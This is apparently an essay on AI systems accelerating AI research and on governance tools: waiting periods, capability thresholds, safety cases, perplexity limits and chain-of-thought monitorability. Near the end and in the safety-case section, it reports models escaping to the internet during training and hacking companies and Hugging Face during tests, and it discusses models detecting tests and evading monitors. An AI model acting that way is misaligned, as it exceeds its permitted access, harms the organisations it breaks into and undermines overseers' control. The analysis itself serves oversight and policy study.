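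OpenAI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI, which has already begun. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Nobody has built such a system. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and considers it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

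Partial automation has a ceiling that full automation lacks. If people still do a share $s$ of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest $a$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/a}.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $a = 10$ this is about 3.6, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark say Anthropic has already run into it, because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. They expect that if people were no longer involved, the pace would depend on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods.

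### How much faster is AI research going?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Company leaders had quoted 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude.

Favaro and Clark also report that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the essay they give the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which is slightly different because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and started climbing in 2025. They say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

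Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, tried to work out what eight times the code means for research. In the simplest version, coding takes a share $\beta$ of a researcher's time before AI arrives. If code output then rises by a factor $M$ and AI helps with nothing else, the researcher's total output rises by $M^\beta$. With half the time spent on coding, that gives

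$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83.$$

Kwa's own central estimate of the speed-up in labour is about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same result and probably helps most with code that matters least. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that overall progress rises with the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55. With the same chips, research would then progress about 1.7 times as fast. This figure is far below eight and rests on several guesses, but it is still a large effect.

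Staff surveys give higher numbers but deserve less weight. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects a literal reading of that figure, which would make AI worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee work four hours for each hour on the clock. Respondents to a wider survey by METR (2026) said AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's earlier research. In one METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

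The best evidence on results is METR's November finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this number was very uncertain. An 80% share would mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's result.

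Other explanations are possible. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that could have sped up progress without any loop. Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). But METR later concluded that the company's August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

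In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers still have to check whether an agent has succeeded, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

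OpenAI's progress has not sped up nearly as much as these success rates have risen. According to a Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on a capability index since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, though the two series are not strictly comparable.

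Google's statements are harder to reconcile. In September, its product lead Logan Kilpatrick described "early signs of recursive self-improvement". In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, had told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Google may have sped up sharply in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting any help from AI as self-improvement, whether or not it changed the overall pace.

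Three companies have automated much of their coding, but their measured acceleration ranges from nothing significant to a doubling. The code figures are therefore little help in predicting how much a developer will speed up.

### What a waiting period does

A waiting period keeps a new model from working on its successor until people have had some time to study it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control. Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work, and the company may lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could extend it.

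A stylised example shows how much time this would add. Suppose the next model would take $L$ days to build with the old model's help, and the new model multiplies the speed of the work by $f$. During a wait of $w$ days, researchers carry on with the old model and get through $w$ days' worth of work. They do the remaining $L - w$ days' worth at the higher speed, so the total is

$$w + \frac{L-w}{f} = \frac{L}{f} + w\left(1-\frac{1}{f}\right).$$

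With $L = 180$ and $f = 2$, the next model takes 90 days with no wait, 97 with Anthropic's 14-day wait, 120 with a 60-day wait and 135 with a 90-day wait. Each day of waiting adds only half a day because work continues with the old model during the wait. The table adds results for a smaller and a much larger speed-up, rounded to whole days.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
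|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 144 | 147 | 156 | 162 |
| 2 times | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

The top row is probably nearest to the present. METR's doubling built up over a year in which Anthropic trained several models, so no single model is likely to have doubled the speed of research. At 1.25 times, Anthropic's rule delays each generation by about three days. The wait matters much more in the bottom row, where 60 days would quadruple the time researchers have between models. The rule is a safeguard against a sudden jump in $f$, and it adds little delay until one happens.

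The control rod comparison is less convincing over several generations. Suppose each new model doubles the speed again and each takes the same amount of work to build. Without a wait, three generations take 90, 45 and 22.5 days. With a 60-day wait, they take 120, 75 and 45. By the third generation, the older model finishes the job before the newest one is allowed to help. The wait has doubled the length of that generation, but the generations are still getting shorter. A fixed wait therefore slows a runaway loop without stopping it. An agency would have to keep lengthening the wait to hold the pace steady, which is a good reason for Amodei to want it extendable.

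### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is computing power. The length of a training run depends on the speed of the chips, and a better AI assistant doesn't change that. If 60 of the 180 days go on computation that AI can't shorten, doubling the speed of everything else brings the total down to 120 days instead of 90. A 60-day wait could then add 30 days, or nothing if the developer can schedule the slow computation during the wait. It usually can't do that with the main training run, which comes at the end, but it could with large experiments planned in advance. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI expects that computing power may hold back progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

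A developer can also finish several models during one waiting period. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a developer finishes a frontier model every month or so, a 90-day wait keeps its researchers about three models behind the newest, a heavier restriction than the example suggests.

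The formula also leaves out the value of what people learn during the wait, which is half of Amodei's case for waiting. Two weeks is enough to run a standard set of tests, but it looks short for an outside review of anything complicated, given that METR's team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's acceleration alone.

### The previous model keeps working

When OpenAI restricted its newest model, Astra, and left the others alone, researchers almost immediately shifted most of the freed computing power to other models. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments on 7 August 2026. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the fall.

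This objection has limited force because Amodei wants a waiting period to remove only the extra speed that the new model would bring, not to stop research. The formula above already assumes that the old model keeps working throughout. OpenAI's figures also measure how chips were used, not how much researchers learned, and experiments on an older model may teach them less. The figures do show that when a developer's previous model is nearly as good, the developer loses little by waiting and the rest of the world gains little.

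### Will the loop close?

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely too heavily on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidy and easy to mark. In company data on real work, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts implied.

Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's pretraining researchers, however, had worked out some ideas with Codex, its coding agent, and one of them said Codex had supplied important insights.

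Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments at which a colleague had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared Claude's suggestion with the colleague's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, chosen because the person's decision was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude was getting better at catching mistakes but was still well behind good researchers at their best.

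Favaro and Clark reply that brilliant ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction. They also suspect that research judgement is another skill that models will lack for a while and then pick up. The 51% and 64% figures are weak evidence for this, since they cover five months and a copy of Claude did the judging.

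The case for a waiting period doesn't depend on settling this argument. If the sceptics are right, $f$ stays close to 1 and the wait burdens developers with little more than paperwork. The wait is most useful if they are wrong. The harder case for Amodei is a middle one, in which AI makes research two or three times faster for years without setting off runaway acceleration. A 90-day wait would then guard against a runaway that never happens, while slowing useful work, including the medical research he hopes AI will accelerate.

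### Where safety work ends

The exemption for safety research leaves a large loophole, because many results in alignment also make models more capable. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full performance, with only the weak model as the teacher. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Developers need an answer to this question to oversee AI that is smarter than they are. But a method that worked at full scale could also help them train stronger models, and under the 14-day rule a new model could start looking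 for one on its first day.

Anthropic decides for itself whether a project qualifies for the exemption. Tech Trenches compares this to the written instructions that programmers give coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore. Ending the exemption would be worse, since it would keep the best available model away from the work that the wait is supposed to help. It would be better to let outsiders check how a developer uses its new model. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into categories such as designing experiments, writing code and monitoring runs, so embedded evaluators could start with usage records. They would still have to judge the purpose of the work, because fixing a crashed training run looks much the same whether the run is for safety or for capabilities.

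Under a legal wait, a government agency would make some of these judgements. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. An agency could misuse the power to extend a wait, but a statute could limit that power by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and by letting developers appeal. The agency would also need a reliable way to tell when research was speeding up, and METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests that even close access may not provide one.

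## Deciding when to stop: capability thresholds and perplexity limits

A developer that promises to stop, or an agency that can make it stop, needs to set a measurable condition for stopping in advance. If the promise covers only models that are "too dangerous", people inside the company will have to decide what that means just when they have the most to lose by stopping. Developers and lawmakers have so far used or proposed three measures: the computing power used in a training run, a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, and its average error in predicting text.

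### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform, and estimate the total for a pretraining run as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data needs about $10^{26}$ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than that, as TensorFeed notes. The law doesn't tell anyone to stop there. It makes large developers publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose for both the California law and the EU's AI Act.

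Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, and an inspector could estimate this from the number of chips and the length of the run without seeing the model. But a fixed compute limit doesn't account for more efficient methods. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match today's $10^{26}$ FLOP model two years from now with a ninth of the compute, and the limit would allow it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes this point in a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute, so Tenobrus thinks prediction error would be a better basis for pacing, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

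### If-then commitments

Since 2023, the leading developers have mostly relied on tests of what a model can do to decide when to stop. In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous ability and promises that if a model has it, the company will not go further until certain safeguards are in place. The company doesn't have to guess when the ability will appear, and it can keep working until then.

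OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas that the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

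Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels," and the company runs early-warning tests that are supposed to flag a model before it reaches one.

OpenAI acted on its commitment in August 2026, when it paused internal work on Astra because the model might be at the Critical level for hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also extended its monitoring rules to all use of Astra with tools. This is how an if-then commitment should work, and OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was certain. But in July, before the Astra finding, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems with no warning from the thresholds, and that incident did the most to change the company's practices.

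Tests also become harder to interpret as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had once tried to solve this problem with a safety margin, testing models early enough that their effective compute could still grow sixfold before they reached a threshold. It dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because nobody could accurately predict the effects of further scaling.

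Applying the current threshold for automated research still requires much judgement. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If more compute and better methods normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by $9^2 = 81$.

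METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate is almost exactly at the threshold. Anthropic also has to compare current progress with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, which may be faster than METR's baseline. It could probably defend saying either that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. In July it had already revised the definition to exclude cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

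### What Anthropic no longer promises

Even a clear answer would not oblige Anthropic to stop, though it probably would have until February 2026. The original 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage in which Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In 2024 the company loosened several details, such as how often it had to run its full set of tests, but kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

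Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, describe the new version as the policy's most significant update so far.

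An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay, which applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. The table compares how this promise and the earlier policy apply to a developer whose safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause | Delay, but only while the lead lasts |
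| All close rivals can show strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival is less careful | Pause | No promise, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

A promise would be most useful in the case described in the last row. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and the middle row applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every close competitor. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

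Anthropic justifies dropping its commitment to pause by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic also had rivals when it made the original promise. Anthropic also says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up with rivals.

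Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic can't. The old promise was valuable partly because it didn't depend on what competitors did, so a regulator or rival could plan around it in a way they can't with a company's intention to consider pausing.

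The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead partly on the ground that other companies' models are risky anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. An April revision made explicit that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and in November it postponed pretraining although no threshold required it to. Anthropic has thus become more willing to delay since it dropped its promise to do so. This is good for safety at present, but outsiders can infer little from it about what the company would do under more pressure. Anthropic is also working on a policy framework for the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

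### Safety cases

OpenAI began rewriting its rules six months after Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was revising a document largely written in 2023 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. The changes announced so far have mostly made the rules stricter, though it is natural to be suspicious when a company changes its limits just as it reaches them.

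The main addition is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear power stations. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that going ahead is safe. Under a capability threshold, the developer carries on unless tests show that the model is dangerous.

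In a safety case for a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company. The developer would support it with narrower claims, such as that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff could shut it down in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. The developer can also use these claims to decide when to stop, because the argument fails if any of them turns out to be false. OpenAI's September pause began when a model got online during a run whose safety case rested on the assumption that it couldn't.

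OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September cover only reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which to block further progress. It also recommends that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning, and that records of agents' actions be kept in storage that nobody can alter.

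OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in the September guidelines, and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how similar parts fail, while each new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks a full and honest version would be far better than current practice.

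Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It now asks for "a strong argument" that risks are under control, instead of listing required safeguards as its earlier policy did. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a strong argument. Both companies still judge their own arguments in most cases, though Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually judge them for every frontier developer.

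### What log-perplexity measures

Pachocki's November essay for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a limit that would depend much less on judgement. He wants developers to agree on a level of prediction error that they won't go below until they have met a stated safety condition.

Log-perplexity, $L$, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is its exponential, $e^{L}$.

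Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.1. The three values of $-\ln p$ are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average is about 1.03, which makes the perplexity about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Most of the total comes from the token with a probability of 0.1.

OpenAI doesn't state which logarithm it uses. Pachocki treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning software normally reports in natural logarithms, so the conversions below assume natural logarithms. Some textbooks and Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* use base 2, which would make GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 a perplexity of 1.99 instead of 2.69. The models would rank the same in either base.

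| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, $e^{-L}$, which rises from 37% for an early chatbot to 47% for a model that does original mathematics. Because this seemingly modest difference applies to every token, the later model gives the correct text of a 100-token passage a probability about $e^{23}$, or 10 billion, times as high.

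Pachocki prefers prediction error to benchmarks because it remains useful as models improve. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, and today's tests would reveal little about GPT-2. Prediction error also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research, which matters to Pachocki because he fears a sudden series of AI-made discoveries in pretraining. He attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to earlier research and spending on compute, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the independent researcher Raschka (2026) took the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining had not stalled.

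Another advantage, which Pachocki does not dwell on, is that developers can forecast prediction error before they train a large model. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report described how the company had predicted the model's final error on its internal code from much smaller runs. A developer could therefore see beforehand that a planned run was likely to cross a limit, and could check the error repeatedly during training. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge give much less warning, because abilities often appear unexpectedly.

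### The proposed first limit

Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they achieve a concrete goal. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. After this first limit, developers would agree on further ones in the same way.

Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and propose using it alongside other evaluations. Passing the first threshold would require monitorability. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how much more intelligent than people AI becomes, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve.

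Perplexity is poorly suited to that broader aim because it compares models with one another, and no score corresponds to being as intelligent as a person or twice as intelligent. Perplexity is better suited to the narrower purpose of making developers stop and check at agreed points.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki has set neither the first limit nor a date for it. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If Pachocki is right that major new abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, a first limit would have to be above 0.70 to be of much use. That would put it less than 0.06 below the score at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

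The safety condition also needs a number, and researchers at OpenAI have started working on one. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test for whether someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. The first changes something in a task and checks whether the reasoning reveals the change's effect on the answer. The second checks whether the reasoning reveals which method the model used, and the third checks whether it reveals some property of the result, such as a deliberate flaw. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes using these tests to study how monitorability changes with more reinforcement learning, pretraining and thinking time.

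A model that knows it is being tested could distort the results, so a measure that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour would help. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers one, an estimate of how many steps of thinking a model's design lets it do in sequence without writing anything down. A low figure would give some assurance that long plans have to appear in the written reasoning, but it would not guarantee that this reasoning was honest. An agreed condition would probably have to combine this measure with behavioural tests, for instance by capping hidden thinking and requiring monitors to catch 99 of every 100 planted attempts at sabotage.

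### Would a perplexity limit measure the right thing?

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses: perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any task people care about, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

The most serious problem is that the limit omits later progress. A developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its models for years, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with hardly any change in its scores. Pachocki would address this by adding "other measurements" to the limit, but those would presumably include tests of dangerous abilities, which already cause difficulties for OpenAI and Anthropic.

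How much the score's weak link to real tasks matters depends partly on what the limit is for. When OpenAI published its graph, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had foreseen which abilities would arrive at which score. In an earlier online debate, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a contributor argued that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics came at a score of about 0.76, but asks how far the lower score caused them, since almost everything about the models was improving at once.

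A limit could still work as a tripwire. New abilities have tended to appear as scores fell, so developers should have better monitoring before they go below 0.70, even if they don't know which abilities they would find there. But not knowing makes the exact limit somewhat arbitrary, and a company that has spent billions on a model at 0.71 will ask why it may not go to 0.69.

Low perplexity doesn't always mean better answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the score can favour the less accurate of two models if that model is more confident. Take two models choosing between two options. One is right 9 times out of 10 and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, so its log-perplexity is

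$$-(0.9\ln 0.6 + 0.1\ln 0.4) \approx 0.55.$$

The other is right only 8 times out of 10 but gives its choice a probability of 0.8, so it scores 0.50, which is the better score even though the model is less accurate. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have raised the same concern. The concern matters most when two models have similar scores, and much less when comparing GPT-3.5 with the models of 2026.

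The spacing between successive limits should depend on the lowest achievable prediction error, which is unknown. It can't be zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the minimum for OpenAI's test data were 0.50, GPT-4 would have removed about 16% of GPT-3.5's avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of what remains. If the minimum were 0.30, those figures would be 12% and 15%. Equal reductions in error can therefore correspond to very different gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point by comparing prediction error to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. As scores approach the minimum, developers would need to place the limits closer together.

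### Whose text, and whose tokens?

All of OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its internal code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this sample because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress. One advantage of private code is that other companies' models are unlikely to have memorised it. But a model's score on this code is a poor measure of how well it understands biology, for example, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the results.

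According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the long flat stretch and sudden fall in OpenAI's graph come from the way OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the sample is small. The age of the code could be one cause. If the sample is recent, newer models may predict it better partly because they trained on public code from the same period, or because earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the sample. There is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI could test for it by publishing scores on several samples from different years.

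Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause a more definite problem. GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, so the score gets worse even if the model is equally good. If the newer tokenizer split OpenAI's code into fewer tokens, the graph would understate progress after GPT-4, but the change would not explain the fall in 2026.

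Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, equivalent to a perplexity of 2.27 and close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested that companies with different tokenizers should report bits per byte:

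$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b\ln 2},$$

where $b$ is the average number of bytes in a token. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, so this score doesn't depend on how a company divides the text up. Suppose MAI-2's tokens average 4 bytes. Its score is then about 0.30 bits per byte. An equally good model with 3-byte tokens would also score 0.30, but its log-perplexity would be 0.61. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, one company could carry on training and the other would have to stop, even though their models predicted the text equally well.

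Bits per byte would solve the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need to share a test set and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki says that perplexity has held up over time, with many research teams working hard to improve it, but those teams all wanted a lower score. Under a limit, a company that wanted to keep training would benefit from a higher score, and could get one by leaving out training data that resembled the test. An outside evaluator could make this harder by choosing fresh text for each test and running the test itself.

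Anthropic has not published perplexity figures. Mowshowitz says the company prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative. He thinks securities law may partly explain this, since Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December after its flotation, and investors could ask why the figures were missing from its prospectus. He would like Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if nobody can yet compare them across companies. A series from one developer, measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, would show how fast its pretraining was improving.

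## Keeping a finished model from the public

Staff are usually already using a model by the time its developer finds that it has crossed a threshold, but the developer can still withhold it from the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and gave several reasons that are easier to judge separately.

### What withholding protects against

*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from the public partly because any customer could have used it to attack other people's computers. The company also expected other developers to reach the same ability before long, so it gave organisations that maintain important software early access to find and repair flaws. Finally, it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs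 while keeping the model useful for other work.

These reasons stop applying at different times. Misuse remains a concern as long as the model would let attackers do serious harm that they couldn't do otherwise. The delay stops helping defenders once a rival releases an equally good model, and safeguards stop being a reason to wait once they work. A company that gives all three reasons can emphasize a different one as circumstances change, so outsiders will find it hard to say when the model should be released.

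All three reasons concern what people outside the company might do, not what a model might do while its developer trains it, tests it or uses it internally. Several of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing and did not depend on a public release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs in July and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured security test gave it access to the internet. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities.

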